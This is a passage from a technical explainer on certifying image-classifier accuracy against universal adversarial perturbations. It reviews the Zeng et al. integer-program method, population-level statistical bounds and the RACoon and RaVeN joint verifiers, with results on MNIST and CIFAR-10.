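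They trained one version of each network in the ordinary way and another by adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step to increase the network's error and then moves the result back into the ball. The adversarially trained networks in the table below were trained with a ball of radius 32/255. Each cell gives the per-sample certified accuracy followed by the shared-perturbation certified accuracy, in percent.

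| Training and test radius | Conv-small | Conv-4-layer | Conv-big |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4/255 | 94.00 → 95.00 | 93.33 → 95.33 | 41.67 → 45.33 |
| Ordinary, 6/255 | 80.67 → 86.33 | 69.00 → 78.67 | 6.67 → 8.67 |
| Ordinary, 8/255 | 52.33 → 63.33 | 40.67 → 52.00 | 0 → 0 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 94.67 → 95.33 | 96.67 → 97.00 | 69.67 → 70.67 |
| PGD, 32/255 | 34.67 → 44.33 | 54.33 → 67.00 | 0 → 0 |

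On CIFAR-10 they certified only networks trained with PGD at radius 8/255, because networks with ordinary training were already too fragile at 1/255. For ResNet-2B, certified accuracy rose from 43.33% to 46.33% at radius 1/255 and from 28.67% to 33.00% at 3/255. For the larger ResNet-4B, it rose from 51.00% to 54.67% at 1/255, but both certified accuracies were 0% at 3/255.

The figures vary widely between runs. The 44.33% for Conv-small at 32/255, for example, has a standard deviation of 9.39 points. This variation affects the size of the gains but not their direction, because the shared certificate can never be the lower of the two when both use the same linear bounds and images. The figures apply only to the images in the batch, but a separate theorem in the paper extends them to the whole population.

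The gains are largest at medium radii. At a small radius, nearly every image already has a per-sample certificate, so there is little room for improvement. At a large radius, the bounds are too loose for either method to be effective. The largest gain is 12.67 points, for the PGD-trained Conv-4-layer at 32/255.

For the ordinarily trained Conv-4-layer at 8/255, about 59 of 100 images lack a per-sample certificate, and a single δ lies in the enlarged failure sets of 48 of them. For ResNet-2B at 3/255, the numbers are 71 and 67. Many of those 71 images were probably misclassified before any perturbation, so no method could certify them. The 2021 competition used a ResNet-2B adversarially trained at the smaller radius of 2/255, and its clean accuracy was only 69.25%.

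### Why the certificate can collapse to zero

The network from the first section shows how loose bounds make enlarged failure sets overlap. With its lower line at slope 1 and a general radius ε of at least 0.05, the linear bound on the margin is

0.5δ₁ + 1.5δ₂ + 0.35 − ε.

The constant falls as ε grows because a wider interval puts the upper line further above an undecided ReLU. The constant is 0.25 at ε = 0.1 and −0.05 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.4 the bound is therefore negative at δ = 0, although the true margin of the unperturbed input is 0.35.

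Every input with a negative constant has the point δ = 0 in its enlarged failure set. If all the inputs in a batch have negative constants, their sets all share that point, and the certified accuracy is 0% with or without a joint analysis. This may have happened to Conv-big, since errors in the bounds accumulate from layer to layer and it is the deepest of the three MNIST networks. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that looser bounds are one reason their largest MNIST network has the lowest certified accuracy.

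Measurements from the 2021 competition support this explanation. The α,β-CROWN team, which competed, also contributed a benchmark with two networks, ResNet-2B and ResNet-4B, both adversarially trained at radius 2/255. Under a 100-step PGD attack at that radius, with a separate perturbation for each image, the larger network, ResNet-4B, kept an accuracy of 61.41%, compared with 54.82% for ResNet-2B. However, plain CROWN bounds certified only 0.24% of images for ResNet-4B, compared with 26.88% for ResNet-2B. At radius 1/255, CROWN certified 23.28% of images for ResNet-4B, so doubling the radius removed nearly all of its certificates.

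This makes certified accuracy a doubtful way to compare architectures, which is one of the uses Zeng and colleagues propose for it. For example, they find that Conv-small has higher certified accuracy than Conv-4-layer after ordinary training and after PGD training at 8/255 and 16/255, but lower after PGD training at 32/255. They suggest that adversarial training benefits from the extra capacity of a slightly larger network. A change in how well the linear bounds fit the two networks could also explain the result, and certificates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

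### Certificates beside attacks

Zeng and colleagues also bounded the worst-case accuracy from above, using three attacks that compute universal perturbations. DF-UAP reduces the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. Cos-UAP changes the direction of the vector of class scores for each image. Adv-UAP first computes adversarial examples for individual images, then uses them to build the shared perturbation. On the PGD-trained MNIST networks, the certified accuracy was below the accuracy under all three attacks, as it must be if the certificate is sound.

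They then applied the attacks and the certificate to networks trained with different defences. Besides PGD training, they tested training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which attacks each image in a single step. They also tested universal adversarial training, which Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, set up as a game where the network's weights are chosen to reduce errors and one shared perturbation is chosen to increase them. The last defence was interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper limits for each neuron from the previous layer's limits and trains the network to classify correctly even with the worst outputs within these limits.

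In the table, "certified" means shared-perturbation certified accuracy in percent, and "loss" means the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, under the strongest of the three attacks.

| Training | Certified, 16/255 | Loss, 16/255 | Certified, 80/255 | Loss, 80/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0 | 72.57 |
| FGSM | 27.33 | 0.10 | 0 | 19.72 |
| PGD | 30.67 | 0.06 | 0 | 3.62 |
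| Universal, with FGSM | 24.00 | 0.17 | 0 | 2.52 |
| Universal, with PGD | 28.99 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.52 |
| IBP | 95.66 | 0.05 | 40.67 | 1.21 |

### Which data set the defence results come from

The captions of both tables in the paper list ResNet-4B and CIFAR-10, but the numbers do not fit. Clean accuracies range from 96.04% to 99.20%, whereas the competition's ResNet-4B reached 77.20% on CIFAR-10 test images. In the paper's own CIFAR-10 results, a PGD-trained ResNet-4B has 0% certified accuracy at 3/255, yet the certified accuracy in the defence table is 30.67% at a radius more than five times as large. The ordinarily trained network loses less than half a percentage point of accuracy to attacks at 16/255, although the paper describes such networks as severely susceptible on CIFAR-10 even at 1/255.

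MNIST is the most likely source. Accuracies near 99% are normal on MNIST, and researchers often test MNIST networks at a radius of about 0.3, which is close to 80/255. The paper lists ResNet-4B with three input channels, as for colour images, which is evidence against MNIST because its images have only one, but the network may have had a different first layer in this experiment. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network could reach 99% accuracy on its training images, but one trained to withstand changes of 80 intensity levels in every pixel is unlikely to.

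Another copy of the published paper by Zeng and colleagues has the same captions and accuracies. Neither the conference's page for the paper nor the introductory page of their code repository has a correction, and the repository page gives no accuracy figures to compare, so the label remains unexplained. The defences can still be compared if all the networks in a table saw the same data, but the figures should not serve as evidence about CIFAR-10.

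### Loose bounds or weak attacks

For the PGD-trained network at 16/255, the certificate gives 30.67% and the strongest attack leaves an accuracy of 98.82%. Part of this gap of 68 points is the distance from the certificate up to the true worst-case accuracy, which is due to loose bounds. The rest is the distance from the true value up to the accuracy under attack, which is due to weak attacks. (The two figures also come from different sets of images. An average over three runs of 100 images moves in steps of a third of a point, so 98.82% must come from a larger set. Such a difference can't account for much of a 68-point gap.)

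Most of the gap is probably due to loose bounds. At the same radius, the IBP-trained network has a certified accuracy of 95.66% and an accuracy of 98.59% under the strongest attack, so the attacks can overstate its worst-case accuracy by only about 3 points, apart from sampling error. The attacks lower accuracy by similar amounts on both networks, 0.06 points for the PGD-trained one and 0.05 for the IBP-trained one. A simple explanation is that IBP training makes the bounds tight and PGD training does not, although the PGD-trained network could instead have a serious weakness that all three attacks missed. Zeng and colleagues likewise attribute the high certificate to IBP training, which directly optimises a certified objective and tightens the bounds on all the neurons.

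In earlier experiments, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018, *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*) found that adversarial training protects better against universal perturbations than against perturbations made for each input. The universal perturbations that still fooled their hardened networks were clearly visible. These results also come from attacks, so they don't prove that the networks are robust.

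The results at 80/255 show that accuracy under a few attacks can be well above the worst case. On the FGSM-trained network, accuracy was 98.10% under DF-UAP and 97.93% under Adv-UAP, but 79.22% under Cos-UAP. Using only the first two attacks would have overestimated worst-case accuracy by at least 18 points, and another attack might reduce accuracy further than Cos-UAP did. On the ordinarily trained network, DF-UAP was the strongest attack, leaving 26.46% accuracy, compared with 41.80% under Cos-UAP.

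At this radius only the IBP-trained network has a certified accuracy above zero, and it is 54 points below the network's accuracy under the strongest attack. The other five networks all have a certified accuracy of 0%, so the certificates can't rank them, although their results under attack differ clearly. These zeros contradict the claim in the paper's main text that universal adversarial training gives higher certified accuracy than ordinary adversarial training at the larger radius. The advantage appears only under attack, where universal training with PGD limits the loss to 1.52 points, compared with 3.62 for PGD training on separate perturbations.

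At 16/255 the order reverses, and both kinds of universal training have lower certified accuracy than their per-sample counterparts. Zeng and colleagues call this surprising and suggest a trade-off that depends on the radius. But the differences are 1.68 points for PGD and 3.33 for FGSM, and chance could easily produce them, since the certified accuracies of the per-sample versions have standard deviations of about 6 points over three runs.

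The paper also proposes using the certificate to indicate which defence works best, because at 16/255 networks with higher certified accuracy lose less accuracy under attack. The order of the five defended networks is based on losses of 0.05 to 0.17 percentage points, a difference of 12 images between the best and worst defences on a test set of 10,000.

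## From a batch of inputs to the whole population

The integer program bounds accuracy only on the images in its batch, but an attacker applies a universal perturbation to new inputs after deployment. Zeng and colleagues prove that if the batch is a random sample from a population, its certified accuracy minus a correction is a lower bound on accuracy over the whole population. The correction shrinks as the batch grows. Because a batch can be unusually easy by chance, the bound comes with a confidence level, such as 90%.

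### The theorem and its proof

For a perturbation δ in the ball, define three quantities:

U(δ) = the probability that the network classifies x + δ correctly, for a random input x from the population,

V(δ) = the probability that the linear bounds prove x + δ correct,

V̂(δ) = the share of the n inputs in the batch that the linear bounds prove correct at δ.

A proven input is a correct one, so V(δ) ≤ U(δ). The integer program computes the minimum of V̂, but what a user needs to know is how low U can go. Theorem 2 of the paper connects the two. For a chosen failure probability ξ, the inequality

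U(δ) ≥ min_δ′ V̂(δ′) − t

holds with probability at least 1 − ξ over the draw of the batch, where t is the positive root of

(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

The proof starts from the perturbation δ* that minimises U, which is the worst one for the population. Nobody knows δ*, but it depends only on the network and the population, not on which inputs happen to be in the batch. For every δ in the ball,

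U(δ) ≥ U(δ*) ≥ V(δ*).

The next step compares V(δ*) with V̂(δ*). Each input in the batch contributes a 1 if the linear bounds prove it correct at δ* and a 0 otherwise. Since δ* is fixed in advance, these are n independent 0–1 variables with mean V(δ*), and V̂(δ*) is their average. Such an average rarely exceeds its mean by much, so with probability at least 1 − ξ,

V(δ*) ≥ V̂(δ*) − t.

Finally, V̂(δ*) ≥ min V̂ because δ* lies in the ball over which the minimum is taken. Combining the three lines gives the theorem.

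The equation for t comes from Bennett's inequality. For n independent 0–1 variables with variance σ², the probability that their average exceeds its mean by more than t is at most

exp(−nσ²·h(t/σ²)), with h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

A 0–1 variable with mean p has variance p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The bound grows with the variance, so σ² = 1/4 is a safe choice when p is unknown. Setting exp(−(n/4)·h(4t)) equal to ξ and taking logarithms gives the equation.

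The solver picks its δ after seeing the batch, but this choice can only push the result down, and a lower bound that is too low is still valid. The proof therefore doesn't need the usual way of handling such a choice, which is to bound the sampling error for all possible δ at once. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, that could make the correction far larger. If the solver runs out of time, its proven lower bound is valid for the same reason. This reasoning doesn't extend to an attack's result on the batch, because a perturbation fitted to some images may do less harm to others.

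The theorem as printed states its bound for one δ at a time, but the proof supports a stronger result. The only random event in the proof concerns δ*, and whenever that event occurs, the bound holds simultaneously for every δ in the ball, including one that an attacker picks after reading the certificate.

The proof also discards two nonnegative quantities. One is U(δ*) − V(δ*), the accuracy at δ* that the linear bounds fail to prove. Zeng and colleagues keep it in a sharper version of the theorem, but computing it requires knowing δ*. The other is V̂(δ*) − min V̂, which is how much more damage the worst δ for the batch does on that batch than δ* does. The paper says that the integer program adds no error because the solver returns a true optimum. This is correct for the optimisation, but the second quantity remains and can be large in a small batch.

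### How large the correction is

At 90% confidence (ξ = 0.1), the root t is 0.035 for 1,000 inputs, 0.115 for 100, 0.28 for 20 and 0.41 for 10. With a batch of 10, the guarantee for the population is therefore 41 percentage points below the share of the batch that is certified. If the linear bounds certify 4 of the 10 inputs, the theorem guarantees nothing, and even if they certify all 10, it guarantees only 59%. Raising the confidence has a fairly small effect on t by comparison. For 1,000 inputs, going from 90% to 99.9% raises t from 0.035 to 0.061.

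Two standard statistical tools give better results from the same certificate. Hoeffding's inequality replaces t with √(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)), which is always smaller than the theorem's t because h(u) < u²/2 for every positive u. Bennett's inequality is stronger when the variance is known to be small, but inserting the largest possible variance removes that advantage.

The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, avoids approximation. The number of inputs certified at δ* follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability V(δ*). Given an observed count, the bound is the success probability at which a count at least that high would occur with probability exactly ξ. The count at δ* is unknown, but the integer program's minimum is never larger than it. Since a smaller count gives a smaller bound, using the minimum still gives a valid lower bound on V(δ*).

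The table shows what each method proves about the population, at 90% confidence, when the integer program certifies 80% of the batch.

| Batch size | Theorem 2 | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.0% | 46.1% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 52.4% | 56.0% | 63.9% |
| 100 | 68.5% | 69.3% | 73.9% |
| 1,000 | 76.5% | 76.6% | 78.3% |

The exact bound is the tightest in every row, by the widest margin for small batches. Even when all 10 inputs of a batch are certified, it guarantees only 79.4%, so no batch of 10 can support a higher figure at this confidence.

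Zeng and colleagues apply their theorem to the ordinarily trained Conv-4-layer network on MNIST at radius 6/255. Using 1,000 images, they conclude with at least 90% confidence that accuracy under any universal perturbation in the ball exceeds 84.73%. Adding back the margin t that the theorem subtracts shows that the program certified about 882 of the images (88.2%). For that count, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 84.8% and the exact binomial method gives 86.8%, so using the binomial method would have raised the guarantee by about two points with no further computation.

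### Why small batches lose twice

A small batch has a large t and also lets the solver fit δ to the few inputs present. The second effect is easy to calculate in the earlier two-input example. Suppose half the population has margin 0.5 + δ and the other half 0.5 − δ, so the true worst-case accuracy is 50%. A random batch usually contains more of one kind of input than the other, and the solver picks the δ that breaks the larger group. On average, the certified accuracy is 37.7% for batches of 10, 46.0% for batches of 100 and 48.7% for batches of 1,000. The linear bounds are exact here, so the shortfall from 50% comes entirely from fitting.

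The results for Conv-4-layer at 6/255 fit this pattern. In batches of 100, the shared-perturbation certified accuracy averaged 78.67%, which the theorem would convert to 67.2% for the population. The batch of 1,000 gave a population figure of 84.73%, which is 17.5 points higher. The smaller t accounts for 8.0 of those points and the higher certified accuracy in the batch for 9.5. Some of the 9.5 may be due to chance, since the 78.67% is an average over only three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.68 points.

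Banerjee and Singh provide cleaner evidence because they ran both the method of Zeng and colleagues and a per-sample verifier on batches of several sizes. Per-sample certification gives each input its own worst δ, so batch size has no systematic effect on it. Any growth in the gap between the two methods should therefore come from the solver having less freedom to fit a single δ to the whole batch. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network at radius 0.08, the gap was 9.5 points with 20 images, 12.7 with 30 and 14.2 with 50. It also widened at each step for the other four MNIST networks, but stayed below 3 points for two of them.

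The obvious remedy is a larger batch, but this can make the integer program much slower. Banerjee and Singh timed the method of Zeng and colleagues on that MNIST network at 2.7 seconds for 20 images and 31.8 seconds for 50. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the time rose from 3.5 seconds for 10 images to 91.7 seconds for 25. They attribute the long running times for large batches partly to the setup, which kept images in the program even when those images already had a per-sample certificate.

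### Splitting a large sample

One can avoid much of the loss through t without solving a large program by splitting a sample of N inputs into batches, solving an integer program for each, and averaging the minima. Each batch's minimum is at most its certified share at δ*, so the average is at most the certified share at δ* over all N inputs. The rest of the proof then holds with N in place of n, and the correction depends on the total number of inputs rather than the batch size. The fitting loss remains because the minimum can still occur at a different δ in each batch.

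Banerjee and Singh's results show how much this can matter. Their verifier certified an average of 54% of images over ten random batches of 20 from MNIST, and applying the theorem with n = 20 gave them 26.5% for the population. If the ten batches had no images in common, they form a sample of 200, for which t is 0.080. The theorem then gives 46.0%, and the exact binomial bound gives 49.2%.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 10, and for five of the seven networks the verifier certified between 25% and 39% of the images on average. For a single batch with such a result, the theorem gives a negative bound. Ten separate batches would form a sample of 100, with t = 0.115, and all five networks would get a positive bound.

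### What the sample must look like

The inputs must be independent draws from the population of inputs the network will receive in use. A certificate based on MNIST test images covers digits collected in the same way as MNIST, but not digits photographed by a phone in poor light. Near-copies are not independent. A thousand frames from ten videos may carry little more information than ten images, although they would enter the formula as a thousand inputs.

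The training images can't serve as the sample. The proof requires δ* to be independent of the batch, but δ* depends on the network, which depends on the images it was trained on. The network may also have larger margins on those images, which would make the certified accuracy too high.

Choosing a network by its certified accuracy causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a developer certifies 20 networks on the same 100 images and deploys the one with the highest figure. Each bound has a 10% chance of being invalid, and picking the best result favours networks for which the batch was unusually easy. The developer can certify the chosen network again on new images or divide ξ by 20, which raises t from 0.115 to 0.180 and makes all 20 bounds hold together with 90% confidence. The same applies to a developer who tries many radii and reports only the most favourable one.

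Researchers sometimes filter the sample as well. Suresh and colleagues leave out images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation. The remaining images are a random sample of the inputs that the network classifies correctly, and the theorem applies to that smaller population. Multiplying the bound by the network's accuracy on clean inputs gives a bound for all inputs. For example, a bound of 60% for a network with a clean accuracy of 70% becomes 42%. The clean accuracy is usually estimated from a sample too, so it needs its own allowance for error.

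### A bound on an average

The theorem bounds the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly, but does not identify which ones. An input outside the batch has no individual guarantee, and neither does an input in the batch that lacks a per-sample certificate, because different perturbations can cause the network to misclassify different inputs.

The errors may also be mostly in one class. In the MNIST example, accuracy above 84.73% allows errors on up to 15.27% of images. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the data, so the bound could hold even if one perturbation made the network misclassify every image of a 7.

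Universal perturbations affect classes unequally. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) reports that a ResNet-18 network trained on images from 100 classes kept high accuracy on many of them under a single universal perturbation. An attacker can also target particular classes deliberately. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compute a single perturbation that makes the network misclassify a chosen group of classes while having limited influence on the others. A bound on average accuracy would hardly reflect such an attack on a small class.

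Certifying each class on its own sample removes this blind spot. With ten classes, 100 images from each and ξ = 0.01 per class, all ten bounds hold simultaneously with 90% confidence, and t is 0.166. This needs 1,000 images and ten integer programs. It is also a harder test for the network, because each class is tested against its own worst perturbation. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* computed a separate perturbation for each class, which reduced accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class to around 10% or less.

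## Tightening the bounds of several inputs together

The method of Zeng and colleagues computes linear bounds for each input separately. It considers the inputs of a batch together only in the integer program, after these bounds are fixed. Their analysis suggests that tighter linear bounds would improve the population guarantee. Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, adjusts the bounds of several inputs together. It searches for the bounds that best rule out a single perturbation that makes the network misclassify all of these inputs.

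### Slopes that suit one input but not a pair

The bounds can be adjusted because the lower line α·z under an undecided ReLU is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN picks each slope by a fixed rule. A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to raise the proven minimum margin for one input at a time.

For a shared perturbation, a high minimum for each input can be the wrong goal. Let δ be a single number between −1 and 1, and let two inputs have the margins

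m₁(δ) = ReLU(δ + 0.3) − 0.2 and m₂(δ) = 0.5 − δ.

At δ = 0 the network classifies both correctly. The first input fails when δ ≤ −0.1 and the second when δ ≥ 0.5, so no δ breaks both. With slope α, the linear bound on m₁ is

α(δ + 0.3) − 0.2.

Its minimum is −0.2 − 0.7α, at δ = −1. A per-sample method therefore chooses α = 0, which gives −0.2, the true minimum of m₁. But the bound is then −0.2 for every δ, including those above 0.5 where the second input fails, and the integer program certifies 0 of 2 inputs. With α = 1 the bound is δ + 0.1. Its minimum is much lower, at −0.9, but it is positive wherever δ > −0.1, and the program certifies 1 of 2. (CROWN's fixed rule happens to choose slope 1 here. It takes no account of the second input, so for another pair it may choose the wrong slope.)

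### A single formula for two inputs

Suppose there are two classes, and two inputs have the linear bounds a₁·δ + b₁ and a₂·δ + b₂. To find out whether these bounds rule out a common perturbation, RACoon's derivation starts from a linear program:

minimise t subject to a₁·δ + b₁ ≤ t, a₂·δ + b₂ ≤ t and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

For a given δ, the smallest permitted t is the larger of the two bounds, so the optimum t* is the minimum of this larger bound over the ball. If t* is positive, every δ in the ball leaves at least one bound positive, and no perturbation in the ball breaks both inputs. Otherwise, some δ makes both bounds zero or negative, and these bounds can't rule out a perturbation that breaks both inputs.

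Changing the slopes changes the coefficients aᵢ and constants bᵢ, and so may raise t*. But this means maximising over the slopes a quantity that is itself a minimum over δ, and there can be as many slopes as undecided neurons. Banerjee and Singh remove the inner minimum by taking the dual of the linear program. They attach a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 to the constraint for input i, which gives t the total coefficient 1 − λ₁ − λ₂. Since t can be any number, the expression has no finite minimum unless that coefficient is zero. The weights must therefore sum to 1, and the problem becomes

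max over λ of min over δ of λ₁(a₁·δ + b₁) + λ₂(a₂·δ + b₂).

The expression to be minimised is now a single linear function of δ, so the formula for one input gives its minimum over the ball:

G(λ, α) = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ − ε‖λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂‖₁.

The aᵢ and bᵢ depend on α, which stands for all the slopes of both runs. For n inputs, the formula is Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ − ε‖Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ‖₁, and a positive value proves that no single perturbation causes all n to be misclassified. With fixed slopes, the largest G over all weights equals t*, so using the dual does not loosen the bound.

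The earlier margins 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ, with |δ| ≤ 1, show where the gain comes from. Their coefficients are 1 and −1 and both constants are 0.5, so

G = 0.5 − |λ₁ − λ₂|.

Putting all the weight on one input gives the per-sample bound of −0.5. With λ₁ = λ₂ = ½, the opposite coefficients cancel and G = 0.5, which proves that no common perturbation exists. Any λ₁ strictly between 0.25 and 0.75 also proves this. Because each per-sample bound corresponds to a particular choice of weights, the maximum of G is at least as high as the best per-sample bound.

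The same derivation covers other norm balls. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of δ, for example, the Euclidean norm replaces ‖·‖₁ in the formula.

### Why any positive value is a proof

RACoon increases G by gradient ascent on the weights and slopes simultaneously, keeping each slope in its valid range and the weights non-negative with sum 1. For the pair with the ReLU,

G = λ₁(0.3α − 0.2) + 0.5λ₂ − |λ₁α − λ₂|.

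Suppose the ascent starts from equal weights and the per-sample choice α = 0, where G = −0.35. The derivative of G with respect to α is 0.65, so the ascent raises α, even though this lowers the per-sample objective −0.2 − 0.7α. At α = 0.6, with the weights still equal, G reaches 0.04 and the proof is complete. The ascent can stop there, before reaching the maximum of 0.3 at α = 1.

If G is positive, at least one of the two true margins is positive at every δ in the ball. This is because each linear bound lies below its true margin, so a weighted average of the bounds can't exceed the larger margin, and G is the minimum of that average over the ball. The argument works for any valid weights and slopes, so stopping early or getting stuck below the maximum can make RACoon miss a proof but can't make it produce a false one. This matters because gradient ascent often misses the maximum, and RACoon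 takes only 20 steps for each set of inputs.

Banerjee and Singh compared joint and separate refinement on pairs of randomly chosen images, using two small MNIST networks and two small CIFAR-10 networks. In all four cases, joint refinement proved that no perturbation breaks both images, but refining the slopes of each image separately did not. Putting the separately refined bounds into the linear program did not produce a proof either. For one of the MNIST networks, it only raised the proven value from −0.2 to −0.05.

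### From pairs to a whole batch

RACoon first runs a per-sample verifier on all k inputs and sets aside those it certifies. A batch of 20 inputs has more than a million non-empty subsets, too many to refine, so RACoon selects only the six remaining inputs with the highest proven minimum margins, which are the closest to being certified. It then refines all 56 subsets of up to four of these inputs. Each selected input belongs to 26 of the subsets and so gains up to 26 new linear bounds for each wrong class.

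With more than two classes, a common perturbation could push different inputs into different wrong classes. For four inputs with nine wrong classes each, there are 6,561 combinations. RACoon optimises the slopes for only one combination, which pairs each input with the wrong class that has the lowest initial bound. It reuses those slopes for the other classes. This is sound because any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, but the bounds for those classes may be loose.

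The last step is an integer program like that of Zeng and colleagues, except that each input has several linear bounds per wrong class. An input counts as certified at δ if, for every wrong class, at least one of these bounds proves that the margin at δ is positive. The extra bounds add linear constraints but no integer variables. The program also keeps the original bounds, so RACoon always certifies at least as much as the earlier method when both start from the same per-sample verifier.

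Pairs of inputs provide most of the benefit. Banerjee and Singh tested an ordinarily trained MNIST network at radius 0.1. When they refined only single inputs and pairs, certified accuracy rose from 26.5% with two selected inputs to 34.5% with seven. Adding subsets of three and four left accuracy at 34.5% and increased the running time from 5.1 to 8.2 seconds. Across the four MNIST networks tested, the larger subsets never added more than one percentage point.

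### RaVeN and the differences between runs

RaVeN, an earlier verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, links the runs of the network more directly. Fukuda and colleagues explain that it bounds the difference between a neuron's values in two runs, layer by layer from input to output.

Under a shared perturbation, the inputs x₁ + δ and x₂ + δ differ by x₁ − x₂, whatever δ is, so the differences between the values that reach the first layer of ReLUs are known exactly. If a neuron receives z in one run and z′ in the other, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) lies between 0 and z − z′. For instance, when z is 0.4 above z′, the output in the first run is between 0 and 0.4 higher than in the second. Separate bounds on the two runs may still allow an output of 0 in the first run together with a large output in the second, which no δ can cause.

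In deeper layers, RaVeN knows only that the difference d = z − z′ lies in some interval from l to u. If l < 0 < u, it encloses the difference of the outputs between two lines:

l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) − ReLU(z′) ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

It tightens these limits where it has more information about the individual runs. For example, if the neuron is off in both runs, the difference between its outputs is 0.

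This precision takes a lot of computation, because the constraints are needed at every layer and a batch of 20 inputs has 190 pairs. For this reason, Suresh and colleagues compared their own verifier with RaVeN only on batches of five. They describe RACoon as matching RaVeN's precision with less computation. In RACoon, the hidden layers of different runs affect one another only through the joint choice of slopes, and no differences between neurons are computed.

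### How much the joint refinement adds

Banerjee and Singh tested RACoon on seven MNIST networks with batches of 20 images and seven CIFAR-10 networks with batches of 10, and averaged the results over ten random batches. The networks were trained with ordinary training, PGD training or one of three methods that optimise provable bounds: DiffAI, COLT and a variant of IBP that also uses CROWN's linear bounds. The largest network, ConvBig for CIFAR-10, has seven layers and 2.5 million parameters, and the smallest have four layers and about 60,000.

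In the table, "fixed slopes" refers to the method of Zeng and colleagues. "Separate slopes" means that α-CROWN optimised the slopes for each input separately before the integer program ran. All figures outside the per-sample column are certified accuracies under a shared perturbation, in percent.

| Network, training and radius | Per-sample | Fixed slopes | Separate slopes | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
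| **MNIST** | | | | |
| ConvSmall, ordinary, 0.08 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| ConvSmall, PGD, 0.10 | 70.5 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| IBPSmall, IBP, 0.13 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| ConvSmall, DiffAI, 0.13 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| ConvSmall, COLT, 0.15 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 85.5 |
| IBPMedium, IBP, 0.20 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| ConvBig, DiffAI, 0.20 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 93.0 |
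| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| ConvSmall, ordinary, 1/255 | 52 | 55 | 55 | 58 |
| ConvSmall, PGD, 3/255 | 21 | 26 | 27 | 29 |
| IBPSmall, IBP, 6/255 | 17 | 17 | 29 | 39 |
| ConvSmall, DiffAI, 8/255 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| ConvSmall, COLT, 8/255 | 18 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| IBPMedium, IBP, 3/255 | 46 | 50 | 63 | 71 |
| ConvBig, DiffAI, 3/255 | 17 | 20 | 25 | 25 |

These figures come from the paper's component analysis. Its main results for ConvBig on MNIST differ slightly, with 81.5% for both per-sample certification and fixed slopes, and 91.5% for RACoon.

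On average, RACoon certifies 10.1 points more than the older method with fixed slopes. Optimising the slopes for each input separately accounts for 5.4 of these points, and joint refinement accounts for the other 4.7. The older method could have gained the 5.4 points by replacing its linear bounds with those of α-CROWN, so comparing RACoon only with fixed slopes makes joint refinement look about twice as effective as it is.

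The two IBP-trained CIFAR-10 networks improve most over fixed slopes, by 22 and 21 points. Joint refinement itself helps most on the COLT-trained MNIST network, where it adds 13 points. With fixed slopes, the integer program certified no more on that network than per-sample certification did. A single δ could therefore violate the bounds of every uncertified image in a batch, an average of 6.2 images out of 20. After joint refinement, the bounds guarantee that an average of at least 3.3 of those 6.2 images remain correct under any shared perturbation.

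Networks with ordinary or PGD training gain only 3 to 6 points in total. Training on provable bounds doesn't guarantee a large gain either. On CIFAR-10, the COLT-trained network and ConvBig each gain 5 points, and ConvBig's gain comes entirely from separate refinement. Each CIFAR-10 figure is based on only 100 images, so a difference of 3 points is three images.

Joint refinement is useful even without the integer program. If no perturbation breaks every input in a subset, then every perturbation leaves at least one of them correctly classified, and these guarantees add up across subsets that share no inputs. Banerjee and Singh found that, on all fourteen networks, joint refinement alone came within 4 points of the full method and did at least as well as the integer program with separate slopes.

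RACoon also tightens the bounds on errors in reading a string of binary digits through a faulty device. For strings of 20 digits and the IBPMedium network at radius 0.3, the older method proves that a shared perturbation causes at most 11 misread digits, averaged over ten strings, and RACoon lowers that bound to 3.

### Larger batches

RACoon's advantage can shrink as batches grow. On the ordinarily trained MNIST network, its lead over fixed slopes fell from 6 points with 20 images to 3 with 30 and 1 with 50. This is partly because the older method does better in larger batches, and partly because RACoon refines a fixed number of inputs, which make up a smaller share of a large batch.

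On the COLT-trained MNIST network, however, the lead was still 15.8 points with 50 images. This is more than the published settings allow, because refining six inputs can raise the number certified by at most six, or 12 points in a batch of 50. The runs with 50 images probably refined the slopes of more inputs, at least separately.

Suresh and colleagues later tested both methods on nine networks with batches of 50, and RACoon led by 0 to 3.6 points. The older method never scored below α-CROWN, and on one MNIST network the older method and α-CROWN both reached 41.6%, compared with 28.8% for plain CROWN. This suggests that they gave the older method α-CROWN's slopes, in which case RACoon's small lead would come only from the joint refinement.

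### Running time

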